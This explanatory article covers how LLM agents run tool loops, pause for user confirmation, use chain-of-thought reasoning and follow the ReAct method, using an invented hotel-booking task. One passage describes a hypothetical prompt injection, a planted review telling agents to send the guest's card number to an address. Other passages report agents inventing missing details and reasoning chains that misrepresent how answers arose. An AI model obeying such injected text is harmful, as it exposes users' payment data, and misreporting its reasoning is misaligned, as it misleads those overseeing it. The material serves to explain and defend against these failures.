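# How LLM agents reason, act, observe and ask for user confirmation

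## What an LLM agent is and the loop it runs

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that runs in a loop with tools, so that its output changes something outside the conversation, such as a file, a database or a hotel booking. The model writes some reasoning, requests an action, gets the result back as text and writes some more, until the task is over or something stops it. The software developer Simon Willison defines it more briefly, saying that an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) calls this a common definition.

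Early agents of this sort, around 2023, were mostly tools for programmers. According to Gunsilius and colleagues, they came into wide use in early 2025 with Claude Code, a product from the AI company Anthropic that reads and edits files and runs commands on a computer. In June 2026, the payments company Visa built its network into OpenAI's ChatGPT, so that an agent can complete a purchase at potentially any merchant that accepts Visa (Associated Press, 2026).

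### How a language model produces text

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, represented as a whole number that identifies one entry in a fixed vocabulary. If the text so far consists of the tokens x₁, …, xₙ, the model computes P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) for each candidate xₙ₊₁.

*DUCTILE* (2026), a paper on agents for engineering analysis, describes how a model's probabilities for the next token become text. A sampling rule picks one token from the distribution, the software adds it to the end of the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the rule picks a special token that marks the end. After "The hotel is fully", for example, "booked" would get most of the probability, but "refurbished" would get some, so the rule would occasionally pick it.

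So the same input can produce different outputs. Gunsilius and colleagues add that the model's parameters stay fixed during use, and that nothing carries over from one conversation to the next unless a program puts it back into the text. An agent "remembers" a hotel booking only when the booking is in its input text.

The text that goes into a model is its context. "Prompt" can mean either the user's instructions or everything the software sends to the model. The second meaning is more useful for agents, because the user writes so little of the text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that OpenAI's coding agent Codex starts a conversation by sending the model standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a statement of what the agent may do without asking, and a note of the folder it is working in, followed by the user's request.

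All of this has to fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens for one run of the model, input and output together. Quality can drop well before that limit. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) calls this decline "context rot" and notes that the usable window is often much smaller than the official one. Agents run into this sooner than chatbots do because every action adds its result to the text. Codex replaces the history with a shorter version once the token count passes a threshold, but anything the shorter version leaves out is no longer in the model's input. For example, if it omits a spending limit the user set in the opening message, the agent no longer has an instruction to stay under that limit.

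### What separates an agent from a chatbot

A chatbot's output goes to a person, who may or may not act on it. The chatbot can explain how to change a hotel booking, but the user has to make the change on the hotel's website.

An agent acts through tool calls. The model only produces tokens, so it cannot open a website or charge a card itself. Instead, it writes a request in a prescribed format, with the name of a tool and its arguments, such as `search_rooms(hotel="Station Hotel", night="Friday")`. An ordinary program reads the request, carries it out and adds the result to the context. Then the model runs again on the longer text.

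That program is the harness. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the equation agentic LLM = LLM + harness. The harness assembles the prompt, runs the tool calls, returns the results and enforces the permissions the user has granted. The two parts usually run on different machines. The model runs in a provider's data centre, while the harness may run on the user's laptop. This separation matters for safety because the model can only request an action, which the harness then runs, so the harness is where a program can reliably stop it.

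Bolin describes two possible outcomes each time the model runs. If the output contains a tool call, the harness executes it and runs the model again. If the output is a message for the user, such as an answer, a report of completed work or a question, the loop ends and control returns to the user. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the loop ends this way, so developers often add a cruder stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds.

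Some systems use a language model and tools without being agents in this sense. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from December 2024, separates agents from workflows, in which a programmer has fixed the order of the steps in advance. A hotel workflow would always look up the booking, search for rooms and offer the cheapest one. In an agent, the model's output determines the next step. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, counts a system as an agent only if it plans, acts, observes and repeats. Under either definition, the same product can now be a chatbot for one task and an agent for another, as when ChatGPT answers a question about hotels and then books one.

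### One task from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an agent to move a hotel booking from Thursday to Friday for no more than £150. (The hotel and its prices are invented.) The harness gives the model four tools: one looks up a booking, one searches for rooms, one holds a room briefly, and one changes a booking and charges the card.

The model starts with a plan: find the booking and its terms, see what Friday costs, choose a room within the limit, get the user's approval, and pay. It then works in a loop, where each turn consists of a thought (written reasoning), an action (a tool call) and an observation (what the tool returns). A 2022 method called ReAct made this pattern standard.

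| Turn | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The terms of the current booking determine what a change will cost. | `find_booking(guest="A. Shah")` | Station Hotel, Thursday night, double room with breakfast, £120 prepaid. Changing the date costs £15. |
| 2 | The same hotel may have rooms on Friday. | `search_rooms(hotel="Station Hotel", night="Friday")` | Double room with breakfast, £138. Same room without breakfast, non-refundable, £129. |
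| 3 | The limit covers the full cost, so only the room without breakfast fits. | `hold_room(night="Friday", breakfast=false)` | The hotel will hold the room for 20 minutes. £24 is due. |

Between turns 2 and 3, the agent asks the user whether the £150 limit applies to the full cost of the night or only to the new charge, because it can't find this out with its tools. With the £15 fee, the room with breakfast costs £153 and the room without it costs £144. The user has already paid £120, so only £33 or £24 is left to pay. Both rooms are within the limit if it applies to the new charge, but only the room without breakfast is if it applies to the full cost. The user replies that £150 is the limit for everything.

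The text grows with every step. The input for turn 3 contains both earlier turns word for word, plus the question and the reply. If the hotel's server had been down, the observation added to the text would have been an error message. Van Duijn and colleagues describe how the model can then produce a corrected call, try another tool or tell the user about the problem.

Next the model writes a fourth tool call, to change the booking and charge £24. The harness requires the user's approval for any call that spends money, so the loop halts at a confirmation point before the call runs, and the user gets a description of the action.

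A lot depends on that description. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) places the decisive checkpoint in a booking just before the purchase or cancellation, and warns that a general "shall I proceed?" may leave out too much. It certainly would here, because a user who says yes gives up breakfast and the right to a refund, perhaps without noticing. A better request would name the hotel, the new night, the missing breakfast, the refund terms, the £144 total and the £24 charge. The user can then approve the change, edit it or reject it. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the application can also send a reason with a rejection, which is added to the text the model works from. If the user approves, the harness runs the call, the hotel's confirmation arrives as the last observation, and the model writes a closing message.

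Real systems stop for confirmation in much the same way. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test for customer-service agents, includes an airline policy that requires the agent to list the details of a change and get an explicit yes before updating a booking. PhocusWire, a travel trade publication, quotes Lai of the travel-technology company HTS as calling booking and paying "write operations" and saying that many of the company's partners want explicit human authorisation at that step. HTS goes further than the invented hotel by having users confirm and pay on a verified device, outside the AI conversation. Only the authorisation comes back into the chat, which keeps the payment itself away from the language model.

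### Reasoning, planning, clarifying and asking permission

These four are easy to run together, partly because they all appear as text on the same screen.

Reasoning is the text the model writes while working towards its next output, such as the sum of £138 and £15. Researchers call a stretch of this text a chain of thought, after the prompting technique that made it popular. Reasoning changes nothing outside the conversation.

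Planning is reasoning about steps that the agent has not yet taken. Some harnesses handle the plan separately (Codex has a tool just for updating it), but a plan is still only text in the context. It makes later output more likely to follow the plan but doesn't guarantee it. The hotel plan included "get the user's approval", but the model could still have written the payment call without asking. The rule in the harness stopped the payment. Calling this text a plan also doesn't imply anything about what happens inside the model. Reid and colleagues use the word for output that people would associate with planning if a human had produced it, and they disclaim any suggestion of human-like understanding or intent.

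A clarification question asks what the user wants. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) gives its question-writing model a workable rule, which is to ask about the user's intent and never about data that the tools can retrieve. Under this rule, an agent can ask "What does the £150 cover?" but not "What does the hotel charge on Friday?", because it can find the hotel's price with a search.

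Agents often skip such questions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews several tests of whether agents ask when they should. In one, agents given incomplete requests tended to invent the missing details rather than ask for them. In another, all ten models asked too little, and the problem got worse as the dialogue went on. In the hotel case, an invented answer would be hard to spot. An agent that assumed without asking that £150 meant the new charge could do the arithmetic correctly, send a valid request and still book a room over the user's budget.

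A request for permission is about one particular action that the agent is ready to take. Anthropic's documentation separates permission from clarification, but both trigger the same pause in the software, which probably adds to the confusion between them. An answer to one doesn't settle the other. The user set the budget by saying that £150 was the limit for everything, but had not yet agreed to a non-refundable room.

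The agent has more reason to ask for confirmation here because it found terms the user couldn't have known about when making the request. "Move my booking for no more than £150" does sound like permission to spend the money, and if the agent had found an identical room for £140 in total, asking again would mostly be a nuisance.

### What the agent can reach, and who else can write to it

Besides requiring an agent to ask for confirmation, developers can limit it with a sandbox, a restricted environment that controls which files, networks and commands the agent can reach. Lecture slides from UT Austin summarize the difference in two questions, "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?" OpenAI's documentation for Codex makes the same distinction. The sandbox sets the technical boundary, and the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing it. For the hotel task,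 a sandbox might let the agent open only the hotel's website and block access to everything else, including the user's email and files, even if the model's output is wrong.

A sandbox doesn't prevent a bad booking, though, because it has to let the agent pay the hotel to complete the task. It may also cover less than the user supposes. The sandbox Bolin describes covers only Codex's own tool for running commands, so tools that the user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

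The model also reads text written by people other than the user. Prompt injection is text placed in a web page, file or tool result to give the agent instructions the user never gave. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes an agent that, while researching a holiday, comes across instructions hidden in a review or in a comment on a listing. Something similar could happen in the hotel case if the search results in turn 2 included a guest review saying that any agent changing a booking must first send the guest's card number to a certain address.

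The attack can work because a language model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions, as David C points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The model only predicts the next token from the text so far. The review is in the same context as the user's request, and either can affect what the model writes next. Developers can make an attack harder by training models to give priority to trusted instructions or by marking outside text as data. But David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection, whereas programmers did solve SQL injection, in which hostile input to a website runs as a database command. He advises relying mainly on fixed safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

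A confirmation point is partly a safeguard of that kind. The harness can enforce the stop whatever the model writes, but a person then decides what happens next from a short description, perhaps the fortieth they have read that day. The stop also applies only to the actions that someone thought to include. If the rule covers payments but not outgoing messages, the agent can send the card number in a message without asking the user.

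The user in the hotel example therefore has two ways to oversee the agent, by reading its written reasoning and by responding when it pauses before the payment. What does the reasoning contribute to the agent's work, and does it accurately reflect what produced the action? Does the pause keep the user in control, or does it only obtain their approval?

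## How chain-of-thought prompting produces intermediate steps

In the hotel example, before holding a room, the model wrote that the limit applied to the full cost and that only the room without breakfast fitted. Language models did not always write out such steps. In the early 2020s, people usually gave a model a task by few-shot prompting, which means putting a few solved examples before a new question. Each example gave a question and only its final answer, so the model imitated them and answered straight away. This worked well on simple questions but badly on ones that took several steps.

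In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) changed the examples in the prompt only by writing out the reasoning between each question and its answer.

### The method on one small problem

In chain-of-thought prompting, a person writes a few examples, each with a question, reasoning and an answer, and adds a new question after them. The model then continues the text. Because every example works through steps before answering, the most probable continuation does too. Wei and colleagues wrote eight examples by hand, used the same eight on four of their five sets of maths problems, and did not change the model's parameters.

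One of their examples is about a man who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The reasoning works out that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The new question is about a kitchen that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. After examples with bare answers, the model gave the number of apples as 27. After the worked examples, it got to 9, roughly like this:

| Reply so far | Next piece of text | What makes that piece likely |
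|---|---|---|
| (empty) | The kitchen started with 23 apples. | The worked example also begins with the starting amount. |
| … It used 20, so 23 − 20 = | 3 | Both numbers and the minus sign are right there in the text. |
| … It bought 6 more, so 3 + 6 = | 9 | The 3 is now in the text, because the model has just written it. |
| … The answer is | 9 | The last sum ended in 9. |

The model does not have to get from the question to the final number in one step. Each token is fairly easy to predict from the text before it, which now includes the model's own intermediate results.

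This also means mistakes carry forward. If the model had written 23 − 20 = 4, the 4 would have stayed in the context, and the most likely final answer would have been 10. A model can write a correction later in its output, but it can't erase what it has already written.

In symbols, let q be the whole prompt (the examples and the new question), let c = (c₁, …, c_T) be the chain of thought, and let a be the answer. The model produces the chain one token at a time, so the probability of a particular chain is

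p(c | q) = p(c₁ | q) × p(c₂ | q, c₁) × … × p(c_T | q, c₁, …, c_T₋₁).

The answer then comes from p(a | q, c). The same network with the same parameters supplies both distributions, so there is no separate reasoning module. To get the overall probability of an answer, one would have to add up every chain that could lead to it:

p(a | q) = Σ_c p(c | q) × p(a | q, c).

There are too many possible chains to compute this sum, and an ordinary run uses just one. Wei and colleagues took the most probable token at every position, which gives one fixed chain for each prompt.

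For an agent, the output *a* can be a tool call instead of an answer. The thought only changes how likely each call is, so the hotel agent's plan could not guarantee that it would ask for confirmation.

### Why writing the steps down helps

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. The computations within a layer run in parallel, so when each step of a calculation needs the result of the previous one, the number of layers limits how many steps the model can do in a single pass, however long the question is.

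According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the depth of the network limits the number of serial steps a transformer can perform when it answers directly, while writing T intermediate tokens raises that limit to T. The limit rises because the model feeds each token back into its first layer, so the next pass can start from it. Li, Liu and colleagues also proved that T tokens are enough for any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve.

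In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) analyzed how many intermediate tokens it takes to change which problems a transformer can solve. They used complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve them. The relevant class for direct answers is TC⁰. It contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length.

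| Tokens written before the answer, for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Hardly anything more |
| About n | Among other things, everything a finite-state machine can recognise |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a standard computer can solve in polynomial time |

Suppose someone shuffles five cups repeatedly, and the task is to say where each cup ends up. Researchers widely believe this problem lies outside TC⁰, so a transformer that answers immediately should fail when the list of shuffles is long enough. If it writes down the arrangement after each shuffle, it only has to work out one shuffle at a time.

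Li and colleagues trained transformers on three tasks that seem to need serial work, including composing permutations. Models that used a chain of thought needed only a few layers, while those without one needed many or failed. On modular addition, which a parallel computer can do easily, a one-layer model could solve the simplest case without a chain of thought.

The written tokens also serve as working memory. A transformer has nowhere else to keep notes from one token to the next, which *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes as a missing "mutable memory". *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of the theory, explains how the proofs use the generated text in place of a Turing machine's tape. To read a cell, the transformer finds the last time the machine was at that cell and looks up what it wrote there. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are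 Computer Program Variables* (2025) provides some experimental support. It reports that the tokens store intermediate values much as program variables do, though only for two artificial tasks and one small model.

These theorems establish what a transformer could compute with ideal parameters, but not that training finds those parameters or that a real model will write a correct chain. Some of the proofs also assume a simplified attention mechanism. The claim that chains let transformers solve problems outside TC⁰ depends on conjectures that most complexity theorists believe but that were still unproven when Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote in August 2026.

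The theory probably doesn't explain the apple problem either, since a large network has more than enough layers to compute two small sums. Writing out the steps seems to help there because the training text contains many examples of "3 + 6 =" followed by "9", and far fewer of a story about a kitchen followed directly by a number.

### The 2022 results

The best-known test in the original paper is GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems with 1,319 test questions. Wei and colleagues compared bare-answer examples with worked examples across several families of models. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. (The GPT-3 sizes are the paper's presumed figures.)

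| Model | Parameters | Bare-answer examples | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

PaLM beat the best earlier result, 55%, with eight examples in its prompt. The earlier result came from a version of GPT-3 that had extra training on such problems and a second model to check its answers.

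Small models did worse with the worked examples. They wrote fluent but illogical chains of reasoning, which led to wrong answers. Wei and colleagues concluded that the method helps only at around 100 billion parameters, although their own table shows that it tripled the score of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. The gains also depended on the type of problem. The largest PaLM solved 94.1% of single-operation problems with or without the reasoning.

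Of 50 LaMDA chains that ended in a wrong answer, 46% were almost right, with an arithmetic slip, a mixed-up symbol or one missing step. The rest reflected a misunderstanding of the problem or made no sense as an argument. When Wei and colleagues had an ordinary program recompute the equations in the chains, LaMDA's score rose from 14.3% to 17.8%. An agent does something similar on a much larger scale when it hands part of its work to a tool.

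These scores are all out of date. GSM8K is easy for current models, and a model with 7 billion parameters can score above 80% on it with no examples in the prompt.

### Which part of the chain does the work

A chain of thought puts an equation into the text, gives the model more tokens to compute with, and may call up relevant facts from training. Wei and colleagues tested whether each of these explains the improvement, using a different set of examples for each. The first set gave only an equation before the answer, the second replaced the reasoning with as many dots as the equation had characters, and the third put the reasoning after the answer. The results below are for LaMDA with 137 billion parameters. MAWPS is a set of easier word problems, and the coin task asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people each flip it or leave it alone.

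| What the examples contained | GSM8K | MAWPS | Coin task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 43.2 | 49.0 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 50.1 | not tested |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 41.3 | 50.7 |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1 | 43.6 | 50.2 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 14.3 | 57.9 | 99.6 |

An equation is useful when it follows almost directly from the question, as on MAWPS. On GSM8K, the hard part is turning the story into an equation, and writing out the intermediate steps in words seems to help the model do that.

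Replacing the reasoning steps with dots didn't improve performance, so extra tokens alone don't account for the gain from chain-of-thought prompting. However, the models tested had never learned to use dots. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) found that meaningless filler tokens can match a real chain of thought on certain artificial tasks. They can't replace it in general because they don't record intermediate results for later steps to use, so a transformer with filler tokens stays within the complexity class TC⁰ no matter how many it gets.

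Reasoning after the answer didn't help either, as the formula predicts. If the answer comes first, the model draws it from p(a | q), and nothing it writes later can change it. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The problem was to find how much water is in a mixture of two fruit drinks, and the right answer is 15 litres. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters opened with "16 liters", reached 15 in its explanation, and then kept reasoning until it got back to 16.

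The exact wording of the examples had little effect on GSM8K scores. When two other co-authors wrote their own reasoning for the same questions, LaMDA scored 15.5% and 17.6%, slightly above its score with the original examples. Wording mattered more on the coin task, where one writer's examples produced a score of 99.6% and another's 71.4%. Li and colleagues point to later experiments in which even examples with incorrect steps improved the results. So the examples probably teach the model very little about arithmetic and mostly just get it to write steps.

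### Leaving out the examples, and taking a vote

If the examples mainly set the form of the answer, an instruction might have the same effect. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues tested this in 2022 by replacing the examples with "Let's think step by step", a method known as zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting. It improved results on several kinds of task but, like the original method, did little for small models.

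Without examples, nothing shows the model how to present its answer, so a program may not be able to find the answer in the text. This can greatly obscure how well the model solves problems. Pushkin and colleagues gave a Qwen model one worked example that ended in a special marker, then searched its replies for that marker. By this count, the model solved 3.0% of GSM8K. When they instead used a second prompt to ask for its final number, it scored 86.9%.

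Self-consistency, also from 2022, addresses the problem that a single chain can go wrong by chance. As *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) describes, the program samples several chains for the same question and keeps the answer that occurs most often. This roughly estimates the sum over chains, since an answer that many probable chains lead to will tend to win the vote.

If each chain is right 60% of the time and the chains err independently, a majority vote of five chains is right about 68% of the time, and a vote of 25 about 85%. If each chain is right only 40% of the time and the wrong chains all make the same mistake, a vote of five is right 32% of the time. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the original experiments, in which voting added 3 to 6 percent on arithmetic for a model with 20 billion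 parameters and 9 to 23 percent for models with 137 and 175 billion.

Voting over N chains requires generating N times as much text, and it can't catch one kind of error. If the hotel user's "no more than £150" is ambiguous and most chains take it to mean the new charge, that reading will win the vote. The chains agree because they come from the same model, and none of them contains information about what the user meant.

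### Training models to reason without the prompt

Developers have since trained models to write intermediate steps without being prompted to. One way is to train a model on many worked solutions, so that it normally answers problems step by step. Pushkin and colleagues attribute the unprompted chains of modern maths models to this kind of data.

The other way is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to scores on its own output. It needs questions whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with a known result or programming tasks with tests. For each question, the model writes a number of chains and answers, and the program gives each answer a score r, say 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Training then changes the parameters θ to increase the expected score:

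J(θ) = E[r(a)], with c drawn from p_θ(c | q) and a from p_θ(a | q, c).

In one common version, the program subtracts the average score for a question from the score of each attempt at it. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets +0.75 and each incorrect one gets −0.25. The update then makes every token in the correct attempts somewhat more probable and every token in the incorrect ones somewhat less probable. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from them, so the questions must be neither too easy nor too hard for it.

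This training doesn't require people to write examples of reasoning. If double-checking a sum or abandoning a failed approach leads to more correct answers, training makes chains of thought that do so more common. The result is a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought without being prompted to. DeepSeek-R1, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, was an early and influential example.

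The score depends only on the answer, so a chain that ends in the right number gets full marks even if it is a poor account of how the model got there. This matters to anyone who hopes to supervise an agent by reading its reasoning.

### What an explicit prompt still adds

The 2022 chain-of-thought prompting method is now mostly useless, and sometimes harmful, for models that already reason. DeepSeek reported that few-shot examples consistently lowered R1's performance and recommended stating the problem without them.

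Pushkin and colleagues measured the same effect on three small models. These are the percentages of GSM8K problems solved, with the best result for each model in the column for worked examples from the dataset:

| Model | Question only | "Let's think step by step" | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B (specialized in maths) | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 |
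| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 |

Llama, which sometimes gives its answer first, still benefited a lot from being told to think. Mathstral scored almost ten points lower when it imitated someone else's example solutions than when it wrote its own. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that the examples distract such a model, because it has to match their style and format as well as solve the problem. These are older models, but the pattern is fairly clear, and larger studies show it too.

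In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) tested eight prompting techniques on ten sets of multiple-choice questions. On eight models without reasoning switched on, a chain-of-thought prompt raised average accuracy by 4.41 points, from 48.27% to 52.68%. On four models with reasoning switched on, accuracy was 70.84% without the prompt and 70.69% with it, a difference well within the noise. More elaborate prompts did no better.

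Written reasoning still matters, but asking for it in the prompt has lost its value. In the same study, switching reasoning on raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 61.20% to 73.94%, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gained 2.10 points. Raising the limit on reasoning eightfold then added only about half a point to two points, largely because the models left most of that allowance unused.

Even the four-point gain may be too low, because the "direct" answers used as the baseline can contain reasoning too. Researchers usually get these answers by asking the model for the answer alone, but many models reason anyway. In November 2026, Ariel and colleagues found that 29 open-weight models still gave long replies a third of the time when told not to show any working under any circumstances. Not all of those replies contained reasoning, but on the maths tests around two-thirds did.

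Ariel and colleagues therefore compared this with a stricter method, in which they wrote the opening of the answer and cut the model off after 16 more tokens. The most accurate model in their study was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that they ran with its reasoning mode off. On competition maths problems, a chain-of-thought prompt improved its accuracy by 2.7 points over the answers it gave on request, and by 16.0 points over those it gave under the stricter method, which left it no room to reason.

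The 2.7 is relevant to whether the prompt is worth using, and the 16.0 to whether the written steps still help. Both are imperfect measures, because cutting a model off can disturb its answers in other ways. The 2022 comparison probably had less of this problem because it used examples that gave only the answer. When Ariel and colleagues put five such examples before grade-school maths problems, the share of long replies fell from 43.7% to 4.0%.

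Chain-of-thought prompting is becoming harder to study because the current flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning turned off. Telling an agent built on one of these models to "think step by step" is mostly unnecessary.

With other models, chain-of-thought prompting can make results much worse. An agent's tool call has to follow a strict format or the harness can't run it, and extra reasoning can interfere with that format. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) tested a reasoning prompt on spatial puzzles with answers in JSON, a format that programs can read. At one difficulty level, the prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7%. But on the task with the most demanding output, 11 of 13 models produced valid JSON less often, and Mistral-7B's share of valid answers fell from 70.4% to 7.3%.

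Regardless of prompting or training, a chain of thought can only use information already in the context or the model's parameters. If neither contains the Station Hotel's price for Friday, the model can't work it out by reasoning, and it may well make one up if it has to give a price.

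## ReAct: alternating thoughts, actions and observations

An agent can find the Station Hotel's Friday price by searching, but it needs reasoning to work out what to search for and what the result means for the task. ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", is a prompting method that alternates the two in the loop of thoughts, actions and observations that the hotel agent followed. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *ReAct* and tested it mainly on PaLM-540B, the largest model in the chain-of-thought experiments. In most tests, they gave the model a few hand-written examples in the prompt instead of training it.

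### A thought is an action that changes only the context

In the usual description of an agent, the context at step t is the sequence of observations o and actions a so far, cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). The agent picks its next action aₜ from a set A according to a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), which gives each action in A a probability. For the hotel agent, A contains all the calls it could make with its four tools.

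Yao and colleagues enlarged this set to Â = A ∪ L, where L is the space of language, meaning any text the model could write. What happens next depends on whether the agent picks from A or from L:

| The agent picks | Effect outside the conversation | Next context |
|---|---|---|
| an ordinary action aₜ from A | The harness runs it and returns an observation oₜ₊₁. | cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁) |
| a thought âₜ from L | None, so there is no observation. | cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ) |

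The language space L is unlimited, so an agent trained from scratch could hardly learn which thoughts are worth writing. A language model already assigns almost no probability to most possible texts, so a few examples can be enough to teach it.

A thought helps only if it makes a good next action more likely. *Mathematical Framing for Different Agent Strategies* (2025) writes the probability of a thought t followed by an action a, given the context c, as P(t | c) × P(a | c, t). This is the chain-of-thought formula with an action in place of the answer. Unlike in chain-of-thought, the context then gains an observation from outside the model, which may contradict what the model wrote.

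Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025), in *ReflAct*, measured how strongly thoughts affect actions in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They computed the entropy of the next action, a measure of how widely probability is spread across the possible actions. It averaged 1.23 without thoughts, roughly equivalent to 3.4 equally likely actions, and 0.30 with them, roughly equivalent to 1.3. When they inserted thoughts with false information, the wrong actions became more likely.

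The whole loop is short:

```
context = examples + task
repeat up to max_steps times:
    output = model(context)
    context = context + output
    if output is a thought:
        continue
    if output is finish[answer]:
        return answer
    observation = run(output)
    context = context + observation
return no answer
```

In the question-answering tests, the model wrote a thought before every action. Household and shopping tasks can take dozens of actions, so their prompt examples included thoughts only in a few useful places, and the model could write a new thought at any point.

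### One question from start to finish

Yao and colleagues gave the agent three actions for answering questions with Wikipedia. `search` returns the first five sentences of a page, or five similar titles if the page doesn't exist. `lookup` returns the next sentence on the page that contains a given phrase, like Ctrl+F in a browser. `finish` submits an answer.

The run below is a shortened version of one of the examples written by hand for the prompt. The task is to give the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into. An orogeny is an episode of mountain building. Researchers call this a multi-hop question because answering it takes facts from more than one page.

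| Turn | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for the orogeny, find the area its eastern sector reaches, then find that area's elevation. | `search[Colorado orogeny]` | It was a period of mountain building in and around Colorado. |
| 2 | This doesn't mention the eastern sector, so look that up. | `lookup[eastern sector]` | The eastern sector reaches into the High Plains. |
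| 3 | The next thing to find is the elevation of the High Plains. | `search[High Plains]` | The name can mean either of two regions. |
| 4 | The one in the United States is the right one. | `search[High Plains (United States)]` | The land rises from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet. |
| 5 | That is the range the question asks for. | `finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft]` | |

The agent can't search for the High Plains until turn 3, because the name first appears in the observation from turn 2. The search leads to an ambiguous title, and the agent picks the right region in its next thought. In the chain-of-thought version of this example, the model states both facts from memory and reaches the same answer in two sentences. If it didn't know the facts, it could write two equally fluent sentences about the wrong place.

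### What earlier systems lacked

Several earlier systems had parts of this loop. WebGPT (2021), for example, used a language model to browse the web and answer open-ended questions. According to Yao and colleagues, WebGPT didn't model reasoning explicitly, and its training depended on human feedback, which is expensive to collect.

SayCan (2022) had a language model propose actions for a robot, and a second model ranked them by what the robot could do in its surroundings. The language model received no feedback on how the actions turned out. Inner Monologue (2022) added that feedback to the text, and Yao and colleagues credit it with the first closed loop of this kind. But they point out that its "monologue" covered only the state of the surroundings and what the robot still had to do. It didn't allow for a thought like "a desk lamp is probably on a desk", which uses general knowledge to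 choose where to look.

### Results on questions and claims

HotpotQA is a set of multi-hop questions, and Fever is a set of claims that the model has to label as supported, refuted or impossible to settle from Wikipedia. Yao and colleagues wrote six example runs for HotpotQA and three for Fever. They made the competing prompts by deleting parts of these runs, so that every method learned from the same questions and claims. They removed the actions and observations for the chain-of-thought prompt, and the thoughts for the action-only prompt.

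The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Voting here means self-consistency with 21 chains of thought.

| Method | HotpotQA | Fever |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Voting | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| ReAct, then voting if it finds no answer | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Voting, then ReAct if the chains disagree | 34.2 | 64.6 |

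These results are modest for such an influential method. ReAct beat actions alone by about two points on each test, and on HotpotQA it did slightly worse than a prompt with neither reasoning nor tools. The search tool probably explains some of this, since Yao and colleagues deliberately made it weaker than the retrieval systems of the time. Searching helped more on Fever, where one small detail can make a claim true or false. Systems trained on tens of thousands of examples were still far ahead, with 67.5% on HotpotQA and 89.5% on Fever.

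Some of ReAct's answers that were marked wrong were also more up to date than the official ones. One HotpotQA question was about the size of a hotel that had grown since the dataset came out. Of the four basic methods, only ReAct found the current figure, which didn't match the old label.

### How the runs failed

To see what went wrong, Yao and colleagues read 200 HotpotQA runs by hand, 50 correct and 50 incorrect from each of ReAct and chain of thought. They classified the incorrect runs as follows.

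| Reason for the wrong answer | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning, including repeated steps | 47% | 16% |
| Search found nothing useful | 23% | – |
| Made-up facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% |
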